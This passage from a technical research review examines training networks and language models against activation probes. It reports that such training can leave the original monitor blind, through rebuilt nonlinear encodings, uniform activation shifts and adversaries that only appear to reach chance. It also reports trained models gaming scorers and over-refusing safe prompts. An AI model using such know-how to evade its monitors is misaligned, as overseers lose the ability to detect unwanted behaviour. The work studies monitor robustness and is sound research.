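A refitted linear probe can find the rebuilt concept, so a natural response is to keep updating the projection. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. Every $K$ steps, they recomputed the direction in which the network currently wrote $x_u$ and removed that direction instead of the previous one. This is a toy version of refitting a linear probe during training.

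They measured how well a linear probe could read $x_u$ after the projection, using $R^2$, the share of the variance in $x_u$ that the probe explains. They also measured the network's task accuracy just after a new removal. If accuracy drops to what is possible without $x_u$, or lower, the network was relying on a linear encoding. If accuracy stays near the best possible, the network is using $x_u$ in a form that the removal does not affect.

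| Runs | Refit period | Linear probe's $R^2$ | Accuracy just after a new removal | Best possible accuracy, with and without $x_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.806 and 0.652 |
| One seed | 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.806 and 0.652 |
| Five seeds | Never | 1.00 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.792 and 0.608 |
| Five seeds | 20 steps | 0.12–0.27 | 0.79 | 0.792 and 0.608 |

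In the one-seed comparison, when refits were infrequent, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of $x_u$ between them. Each removal then also removed part of the core features, so accuracy fell below what the network could have achieved without $x_u$. With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe recovered almost nothing about $x_u$, but a small nonlinear network predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

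The threshold is uncertain because the comparison of refit periods used a single random seed. In that comparison, refitting every 20 steps gave a linear encoding, but a separate experiment with the same period and five seeds ended with a nonlinear code. In the five-seed runs, the network also first rebuilt the concept linearly, and a linear probe read it well for about 500 steps. A nonlinear code then took over in every seed, and by step 600 to 800 new removals barely affected accuracy. The evidence that frequent refits can produce a nonlinear code is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

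The code is approximately a product of the unwanted feature and the core features. Suppose a core feature $c$ and the unwanted feature $u$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a layer contains the two numbers $c$ and $cu$. When $u = 1$, the pair is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. When $u = -1$, it is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Both cases have a mean of $(0, 0)$, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The covariances differ, because the two numbers agree in the first case and disagree in the second. A probe that can multiply the two numbers recovers the feature, since $c \times cu = u$. The theory of limited discriminators predicts this weakness, because a linear probe enforces only equal means.

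ReLU units produce such products without any special training. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(c + u)$, where $c$ is now 2 or $-2$. When $c = 2$, changing $u$ from $-1$ to 1 raises the output from 1 to 3. When $c = -2$, the sum is negative and the output is 0 either way. On average, the change in $u$ raises the output by 1, and a linear removal can cancel this average effect. After that, the same change raises the output by 1 when $c$ is positive and lowers it by 1 when $c$ is negative, so the direction of $u$'s effect depends on the sign of $c$. Fel and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could read $x_u$ in this way even in an untrained network, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Frequent refits strengthened the code and trained the later block to read it.

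The linear rebuild comes first because the head can already read it, so it lowers the loss from the first step. The nonlinear code helps only once a later block can decode it, and training does little to teach that block to decode while the code is weak. When Fel and colleagues took out the later block, leaving a linear head, frequent refits reduced accuracy to chance because the network could not use the nonlinear code and each removal took away more of the core features.

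Standard GAN advice is to keep the discriminator close to its optimum. In this toy network, keeping a linear reader up to date led the network to encode the concept in a form that linear readers miss. When the reader was refit slowly, the result looked more like GAN cycling, with detection failing after each refit and recovering as the concept grew back. But the toy network is a severe test, because the projection blocks the linear route completely and the task strongly rewards the concept. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs on language models, some of which refitted a probe after every update, nonlinear probes found little that linear ones missed.

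### Levels of monitoring and the Waterbirds experiment

"The monitor failed" can mean that one probe failed or that no monitor could find the concept. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original monitor may change.

| Level | Reader | What success at this level suggests, if the levels above it in the table fail |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe | The original monitor still works |
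| L2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The concept has a new direction |
| L3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept has a nonlinear code |
| L4 | A probe at another layer of the same model | The concept is readable elsewhere in the network |
| L5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The behaviour is visible from outside, whatever the activations contain |

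They tested the first four levels on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images had a matching background, so a classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. They used DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, as the classifier and scored it by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, it scored 51.6%.

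The penalties in this experiment target how much the classifier's output $s$ depends on the background, not whether the activations represent the background. Fel and colleagues estimated a background direction $d$ from photographs of 64 birds on both backgrounds. The Gradient penalty is $(\nabla s^\top d)^2$, the squared rate of change of the output as the activation $h$ moves along $d$. The Gradient × Input penalty multiplies this by $(h^\top d)^2$. At the last layer, with the whole network trainable, penalties of this kind raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

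When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the network re-encoded the background along a new one, as the linear model predicts. Updating the direction often enough kept the penalty on the direction that encoded the background. With Gradient × Input and an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update. With updates every 500 or 5,000 steps, the classifier's dependence on the background grew back between updates. These results average ten runs, so they are firmer evidence than the refit comparison in the toy network, although the two experiments measure different things.

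Training could also remove some of the background information from the activations. Gradient × Input is small if the output ignores the background, but also if the activations contain little of it, and the encoder can remove it directly. In a measurement with three seeds, the original direction fell to near chance, and refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, so the missing information had not simply moved into a nonlinear code. The monitor's failure here partly reflected a real loss of information. Blocking the gradient through the factor $h^\top d$ kept the background readable.

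The nonlinear case appeared under LEACE, a method that removes a concept by equalising the class means. When LEACE was applied at the ninth block, the AUROC of the original direction fell to 0.44 and that of a refitted linear probe to 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two blocks later, linear probes could decode the background again. As in the toy network, the covariances of the land and water images still differed after the removal, but this does not show that DINOv2 used exactly the same product code. A separate test refitted LEACE at the last layer at every step. On activations recorded just before the removal, a nonlinear probe never beat a linear one by more than 0.004. This fits the finding that a nonlinear code is useful only if later layers can decode it.

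If the probes at L1, L2 and L3 all fail, the concept may be gone from that layer or may be encoded in a way that none of them can detect. A concept encoded as products of several core features, or spread over many token positions, could escape the nonlinear probes that work here. The toy network suggests a behavioural check. If performance right after a new removal is higher than any model could achieve without the concept, the network is still using the concept.

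## Earlier experiments with adversaries on hidden layers

Between 2015 and 2023, researchers often trained a network against a classifier that read one of its hidden layers. They wanted to remove an attribute, such as the gender of a text's author, from that layer while keeping it useful for a task. The part of the network up to that layer is called the encoder, and the classifier is called the adversary. This is the closest precedent for training against an activation monitor, because the adversary reads activations and its gradient reaches the encoder. However, these researchers counted it as success if nobody could recover the attribute, whereas losing a monitor's signal is desirable only if the behaviour has also stopped.

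### Gradient reversal

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, had labels for one kind of image, such as computer-generated digits, and wanted to classify another kind, such as photographed house numbers. If a hidden layer represents both kinds in the same way, a classifier trained on the first should also work on the second. Their network has an encoder with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$, and an adversary with weights $\theta_d$ that guesses which kind of image it is reading. The objective is

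$$E = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

where $L_y$ is the label predictor's loss and $L_d$ the adversary's. The encoder and the label predictor minimise $E$, and the adversary maximises it by reducing its own loss.

Each training step uses a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of image. The encoder computes a hidden vector for every image. The label predictor reads the vectors that have labels, and the adversary reads all of them. Both then send gradients back towards the encoder. A gradient reversal layer sits between the adversary and the encoder. It passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary therefore learns in the ordinary way, while the encoder's update, with learning rate $\mu$, becomes

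$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Suppose increasing one activation would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.1 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. Training to reduce both losses would push the activation down. With gradient reversal and $\lambda = 1$, the encoder receives a gradient of $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, so training pushes the activation up. This makes the label prediction slightly worse but raises the adversary's loss by more.

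In their deep networks, Ganin and colleagues raised the encoder's $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1, so that it would not receive noisy gradients from an untrained adversary. On the digits, the method closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on generated images alone and training on labelled photographs. In a separate experiment on product reviews, they trained a new linear classifier on the finished hidden vectors. It was worse at telling the two kinds of review apart than a classifier trained on hidden vectors from an ordinarily trained network.

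*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) points out that gradient reversal uses the original minimax loss, so the gradient can vanish when the adversary learns quickly. The usual GAN remedy is to train the generator with inverted labels, but the real data in a GAN stay fixed. If both groups of hidden vectors can move, this remedy can make the two networks oscillate, because the adversary can respond to a successful encoder by flipping the sign of its predictions. A policy's activations also move on both harmful and harmless replies, but a monitor's penalty usually pushes scores in only one direction, so the penalty doesn't reward this flip in the same way.

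### A fresh classifier after training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute meant that the attribute had been removed from the encoded text. Their encoder, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), turned each tweet into one vector. They trained it on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a removed emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The adversary tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age from the vector. The data were balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

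After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on the same data, with the same architecture as the adversary. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the fresh classifier's was 56.0%. The table gives distances from 50% in percentage points, because an accuracy of 49% is as informative as one of 51%.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier after ordinary training | Adversary during adversarial training | Fresh classifier after adversarial training |
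|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mention, race | 21.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Mention, gender | 10.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Mention, age | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the readable signal at best and 16% at worst, even though the adversary performed close to chance in most cases.

The two-parameter GAN of Mescheder and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Let the attribute be $s = \pm 1$, and let the encoder write $\theta s$ into one activation, which the adversary multiplies by $\psi$. The adversary is right when $\psi\theta$ is positive and wrong when it is negative, so the two parameters cycle as before. The adversary's accuracy averages 50% over a full cycle, but a fresh classifier could read $s$ perfectly at every point except the two where $\theta = 0$. Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether their encoders cycled, but *Null-sampling for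 Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that an encoder may learn to elude the adversary instead of discarding the attribute, and that cycles can arise however large the adversary is.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether overfitting explained the result, since the encoder and adversary might have learned to remove the attributes from the training tweets but not from new ones. They trained fresh classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These classifiers were 58.1% to 64.3% accurate, so the attributes were still readable in tweets the adversary had trained on.

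In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) found that the fresh classifier for the mention task generalised poorly to new samples, and concluded that it relied on correlations peculiar to the original data. The mention rows of the table are therefore less certain. The sentiment result has better support, since a fresh classifier reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had not seen.

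Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 cut the gender signal from 8.5 points to 5.4, but no larger size improved on 300 units for sentiment and race. With $\lambda = 5$, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. Two adversaries did worse than one on sentiment and race, leaving a signal of 7.4 points, and five did better, leaving 4.8. The main task did not train at all with ten adversaries. Restarting the adversary at intervals, a simple form of refitting, did not improve the results further.

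Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) later found a much larger gap in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies while using gradient reversal to train it against gender classifiers. These adversaries ended with accuracy close to chance, but new classifiers then identified gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 97% after ordinary training. The adversarial training had therefore removed nothing that a new classifier needed. It also did not reduce the gender gap in the profession predictions.

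Behaviour can also improve while the attribute stays readable. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, trained a sentiment classifier on tweets in which dialect and sentiment were correlated. Training against one adversary reduced the difference in true-positive rates between the two dialect groups from 31.8 points to 13.0 and raised sentiment accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3%. A linear classifier could still read the dialect from the hidden layer with 84% accuracy, only slightly below the 86% after ordinary training. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the pretrained part of the encoder, which they kept fixed. A similar result would be good when training against a monitor, because the model would behave better and the information the monitor reads would remain in the activations.

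They also found that multiple adversaries tended to learn the same thing, so adding more made little difference. A penalty that pushed the adversaries' internal representations to be orthogonal made the results more stable and cut the gap to 8.4 points, but the dialect was still just as easy to detect.

### Probes that use the wrong features

These experiments assume that the adversary uses the intended attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it may use something else even when the attribute alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

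A small example shows why. Each hidden vector $(m, c)$ contains a task feature $m$ and a concept feature $c$. The positive examples of the concept are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and the negative ones are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The sign of $c$ classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights $m$ and $c$ equally does too, but with a margin of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so training is biased toward it. The task feature increases the margin because it has the same sign as $c$ on the two examples closest to the boundary $c = 0$.

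Removing this probe's direction changes the first entry from $m$ to $(m - c)/2$, so a task classifier that uses only that entry now depends on the concept, which it didn't before. Penalizing the probe's score has a similar problem, because training can lower the score by changing $m$ without changing $c$.

Kumar and colleagues also proved, under similar assumptions, that for any linear encoder that removes the concept, there is another that keeps some of it, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy, and has a larger margin on the main task. The adversary's accuracy therefore can't be used to tell the two encoders apart, and the main task favours the one that keeps some of the concept. The proofs assume a frozen representation with separate task and concept features, so the experiments dropped these assumptions.

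In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions. The researchers compared each model with a clean model, trained on data where the concept did not vary, by measuring accuracy on examples that break this correlation. Adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation words but left a substantial amount. On two Twitter datasets and a synthetic one, it did not significantly reduce reliance on the unwanted concept. When applied to a clean classifier, adversarial training made it start using the concept after about six iterations.

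The adversary's accuracy also stopped well above 50%. If contradiction and negation agree in 80% of examples, an adversary can predict negation with 80% accuracy from a layer that encodes only contradiction. The target AUROC for a monitor may likewise be above 0.5 if legitimate features are correlated with the unwanted behaviour. Reaching that target would not prove that the concept was removed, because a layer that still contains it can give the same score.

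### A game with a solution

Ravfogel and colleagues avoided the unstable game by restricting both players. They kept the hidden vectors $x_n$ fixed and allowed only a projection $P$, which removes $k$ directions, and a linear predictor with weights $w$:

$$\min_w \max_P \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\, w^\top P x_n\big)$$

Here $y_n$ is the concept label and $\ell$ the predictor's loss. For linear regression on centred data, the solution is to remove one direction, the covariance between the vectors and the label. For classification, they found no closed formula. They replaced the set of projections with its convex hull, which made each side's problem convex, and alternated gradient steps. The method worked in their tests, although convexity alone does not prevent cycling, since the two-parameter GAN with a linear loss is also convex for each side and still cycles. Removing a single direction from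 frozen BERT vectors cut accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the share of the larger class, while accuracy at predicting profession fell by 0.3 points.

*LEACE* (2023) dispenses with adversarial training. It proves that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each score with the average for its class cannot increase the expected loss. When the class means are equal, a linear predictor's average scores are equal too, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.

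Many edits equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For a concept with two classes, let $d$ be the difference between their means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - d\,\frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

Suppose the hidden vector is $(n + s, n)$, where $s = \pm 1$ is the concept and $n$ is independent noise with variance 1. The means for the two values of $s$ differ only in the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives $(0, n)$, which also discards the $n$ it contained. LEACE uses the second entry to isolate $s$ in the first, subtracts only $s$, and returns $(n, n)$.

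The guarantee covers convex losses, such as those used to fit probes, but not every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can still be informative when the two classes have equal mean scores. For example, suppose three of four harmful replies score 1, the fourth scores −3 and every harmless reply scores 0. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 catches three quarters of the harmful replies with no false alarms.

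Giving men and women the same mean vector over a whole dataset also allows differences within parts of it, such as between male and female nurses. On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE cut the gender gap in a profession classifier's true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084 when the classifier was left unchanged. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers either. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, linear classifiers predicted it at close to chance, but small nonlinear ones were still more than 90% accurate. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. It also leaves open whether a network could get around the erasure by learning a nonlinear code as training continues,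 as Fel and colleagues' toy network later did.

### GAN failures in these experiments

In the most important result, the adversary scores near chance but a freshly trained classifier succeeds. This is not one of the four GAN failures, and if you look only at the adversary's score, it looks like a GAN that has converged.

Researchers reported non-convergence more often than any other failure. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) warns that the wrong settings make training diverge quickly, and *BLIND* (2022) calls adversarial training "highly unstable and impractical" for its task. In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent can violate the conditions for convergence. More accurate numerical solvers improved their results by up to 3.5% in less than half the iterations. All of these adversaries trained alongside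 the encoder, as a probe does when it is refitted during training.

Researchers discussed vanishing gradients more than they measured them. Edwards and Storkey (2015) noted in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that, as in GANs, an adversary can be too good or too poor to give useful gradients. They found it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%. Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries were too weak, staying near 50% accuracy while readable information remained.

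Elazar and Goldberg's test on the training tweets counts against one form of discriminator overfitting, but they did not compare the adversary's own accuracy on training and new tweets. Mode collapse has only a loose counterpart in these experiments. Edwards and Storkey noted that an encoder could defeat any adversary by giving every input the same hidden vector, so the objective needs a task loss or something similar. The sentiment classifier that stayed at 50% with $\lambda = 5$ may have collapsed in this way, but Elazar and Goldberg did not report how varied its hidden vectors were.

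## Language models trained with gradients through the monitor

Researchers have shown that models optimised directly against activation detectors can keep an unwanted behaviour while the detector's score falls. Developers who train against a probe want the behaviour itself to change, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether it does.

In a small early test, Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies in the 100 they tested, from a single run. In a side experiment with ten probes, they tried penalty weights from 1 to 1,000. The share stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, so a stronger penalty did not reliably help. The frozen probe lost little accuracy, with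 an AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and a newly fitted probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that training with the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies and mostly kept their order.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The most detailed study of this kind is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues. To test whether a probe could instil good behaviour in a model that lacked it, they started with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that removes the direction in activation space associated with refusing. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had a moderation mechanism.

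Training lasted up to 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote replies of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe read every token of these replies at layer 19, and the gradient of the hinge penalty updated only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). The KL penalty on harmless exchanges had a weight of 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. After each step, the continuously updated linear probe trained for another 2,000 steps, and the set of 16 nonlinear probes for 500. The discriminator in the original GAN experiments trained for only one step per generator update, so these probes should have stayed much closer to their optimum.

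StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, based on how much usable help it gave to a harmful request. Libon and colleagues also measured utility, the model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, relative to the starting model. Among the saved copies from each run that kept at least 95% of their utility, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness on 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table gives the harmfulness of the chosen copies on 40 prompts from a separate dataset, ClearHarm.

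| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Training against frozen probes mostly failed. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on JailbreakBench stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe. Refitting the probe worked, and whether it continued from its old weights or started again made no consistent difference. The individual numbers are rough, since scoring the same copies again on the same 40 prompts changed the results by up to 0.16. The number of probes also mattered little. On Mistral, sets of 1 to 64 nonlinear probes gave nearly the same trade-off between harmfulness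 and utility.

The frozen probe failed in a simple way. During training, the activations of harmful and harmless replies moved together, in the direction opposite to the probe's weights $w$. If every activation moves a distance $s$ in that direction, each score changes by the same amount:

$$z\!\left(h - s\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) = z(h) - s\,\|w\|$$

A large enough shift $s$ moves the activations of every harmful reply to the safe side of the boundary without bringing them any closer to those of harmless replies. Later layers can correct for a constant shift, so the text need not change. The continuously updated and retrained probes followed the activations instead, turning by up to about 90° from their initial directions.

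A perfectly uniform shift would leave the frozen probe's AUROC unchanged, and lowering the threshold would repair the probe. Libon and colleagues report post-training AUROCs for newly fitted linear probes, which they tested on 250 held-out examples per class. For harmfulness, these probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 after training against continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models. They did equally well after training against frozen probes. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda had left open whether one could train against a frozen probe and still fit a working probe to the final model. In these experiments one could. Some later layers did become harder to read, but only after training against continuously updated probes.

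These tests mostly show whether the trained model represents harmfulness when it reads harmful text written by people or by other models. They are less informative about a monitor's accuracy on the trained model's own replies. In one example, the model answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but it could equally be a false alarm triggered by the word.

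The change in behaviour survived a prefill attack and a new round of abliteration, but not further training on harmless conversations. Under the prefill attack, which forces the reply to begin as if the model had agreed, the updated runs had harmfulness scores between 0.01 and 0.14, compared with 0.77 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama before training. Abliteration changed the updated models' scores by at most 0.07, but raised the score of the standard, refusing version of Llama from 0.09 to 0.76. Three passes of further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while standard Llama's score barely changed. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrides the small adapter that contains the new behaviour.

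### Honesty

The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Libon and colleagues fitted the probes to honest and deceptive answers from prompts that instruct the model to deceive. They applied the penalty at 16 layers instead of one and trained for up to 30 steps. They measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say otherwise. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief.

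The base model was honest on 47% of the prompts. Training against an updated linear probe raised this to 63%, 16 nonlinear probes to 70%, and 16 linear probes to 75%. Utility stayed close to its starting value. When a prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the base model invented whistleblowers and leaked documents, while the trained model said the claim was false and described the fossil evidence.

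New probes still separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on data like that used in training. On answers from MASK, the benchmark where behaviour improved, a probe fitted to the same training data reached only 0.73 on the base model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. This weak detection may be a good sign, because a model that had learned only to produce activations the probe classifies as honest would have been unlikely to become more honest on text where the probe is inaccurate.

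### Harmless readings of harmful requests

The models trained on harmfulness seldom refused. Libon and colleagues had another language model sort the replies into eight categories, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies from the selected models with updated probes. In many replies, the model reinterpreted the request as a harmless one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked how to evade taxes, it listed legal ways to pay less. Other replies, such as a program made up of placeholders, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, particularly from Mistral, was broken text that repeated a sentence or counted upwards until the reply ended. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* also reports harmless reinterpretations,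 and replies that open with flattery and turn to unrelated subjects.

The harmless readings are not a good example of mode collapse. A collapsed generator gives nearly the same output whatever noise it receives, but the recipe and the tax advice still depend on the prompt. Training removed one kind of reply, as intended, and left the replies to harmless prompts largely unchanged. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that can look dangerous, no selected model refused more than 6%. The broken text looks more like collapse, since many different prompts end in the same sort of repetition. But the study reports only the share of replies in each category, not how similar the replies are to one another, so its results can't show whether this is mode collapse.

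The hinge also creates less pressure to collapse than a fixed GAN discriminator, which favours its single highest-scoring sample. The hinge loss is zero for every token past the margin, so a fajita recipe and a page of tax advice can tie for the best possible loss. The penalty doesn't distinguish good safe replies from bad ones. This explains why the replies vary and why some are poor. The honesty-trained model did not produce broken text, perhaps because an honest answer to a loaded question is already close to what the model would say without the pressure.

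### The original probe after training

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models, data and KL penalty, and compared it with using a harmfulness score as a reward. They also applied the probe from before training, unchanged, to the trained model and measured its AUROC, which the first study had not done.

In their runs, the original probe largely stopped working when gradients passed through a probe during training. Its AUROC on 1,000 held-out answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted after every update. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the information was still in the activations, but a monitor deployed before training would have missed most of it.

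Several comparisons suggest that the gradient through the probe caused its AUROC to fall. The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 in a control run with no harm penalty, and 0.84 to 0.86 when the probe supplied only a reward and no gradient passed through its score. Fel and colleagues also tested a penalty whose gradient reaches the policy only through its output token probabilities. When they added the fixed original probe's hinge term to this penalty, the probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. Their separate experiment on reward hacking in a number puzzle had a similar outcome. Each harmfulness setting ran with one random seed, but the pattern holds across two models and many penalty strengths.

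Refitting the probe determined whether behaviour changed. After 50 updates, Fel and colleagues' runs with a fixed probe had stalled at a harmfulness of 0.53 to 0.62 on JailbreakBench, while those with a refitted probe reached 0.05 to 0.07. Libon and colleagues also found that refitting mattered. But the models trained with a refitted probe answered only 36% to 52% of the safe XSTest prompts, which is far more over-refusal than Libon and colleagues found. Fel and colleagues measured over-refusal at the end of the run, while Libon and colleagues measured it on a copy of the model chosen for its utility. The training prompts also differed. Fel and colleagues trained on 32 harmful prompts per update and no harmless ones.

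The best reward in their experiments came from a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, which they read from a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes a reply, the frozen copy reads it, and each token receives a penalty for the harm that follows it:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k z_{t+k}$$

Here $z_{t+k}$ is the harm score $k$ tokens later, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes distant tokens count less. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the scores for token $t$ and the two tokens after it are 0, 0 and 2, the penalty for token $t$ is 0.5, so training discourages a harmless-looking opening that leads to a harmful sentence. Short horizons worked best. With a horizon of about 100 tokens, the penalty spread over the whole opening of the reply, and the models became much easier to attack with a prefill.

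To compare the methods fairly, Fel and colleagues also required saved copies to answer at least 80% of safe XSTest prompts, because a model that outputs nothing scores zero for harm. The table shows the copies they selected.

| | Mistral, gradient through probe | Mistral, reward from frozen copy | Llama, gradient through probe | Llama, reward from frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness on JailbreakBench | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
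| Safe prompts refused | 2% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Before training, harmfulness was 0.70 on Mistral and 0.71 on Llama, and the models refused 2% of the safe prompts. The reward reduced harm much further and kept the original probe, but it made both models refuse more. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of direction. Harmfulness under a prefill was 0.31 to 0.44 when Fel and colleagues used linear probes on the frozen copy, and 0.02 to 0.04 when they used a difference of means.

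The change in the harmfulness direction does not explain why the original probe lost accuracy. Training through a probe rotated the difference of means by up to 62° on Mistral, but the frozen-copy reward rotated it by about 50° and still left the original probe at 0.84. Probing a different layer would not have helped either, because original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the penalty acted at layer 19. This happened because the gradient also changes the earlier layers that produce the activation.

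### Long runs

Fel and colleagues then trained for much longer. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its sign would have given 0.70. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 at every layer. A small nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in the run without a harm penalty, so these results show little sign of the nonlinear code that their toy network developed.

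Training through the probe also increased the length of the activation vectors in these runs. Fel and colleagues excluded a token from training if its vector was more than twice the usual length, so once the policy pushed a token past that limit, the hinge penalty no longer corrected it. A low loss could then mean that many tokens had passed the limit. By update 1,000, both models answered a harmful prompt with loops of meaningless fragments.

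The original probe still performed well after training with the frozen-copy reward, with an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But replies to harmful prompts grew to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, some barely grammatical. The models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. Changes in the policy's activations cannot make a frozen copy worse at detecting the concept, but the policy can still learn to produce text that the copy scores well.

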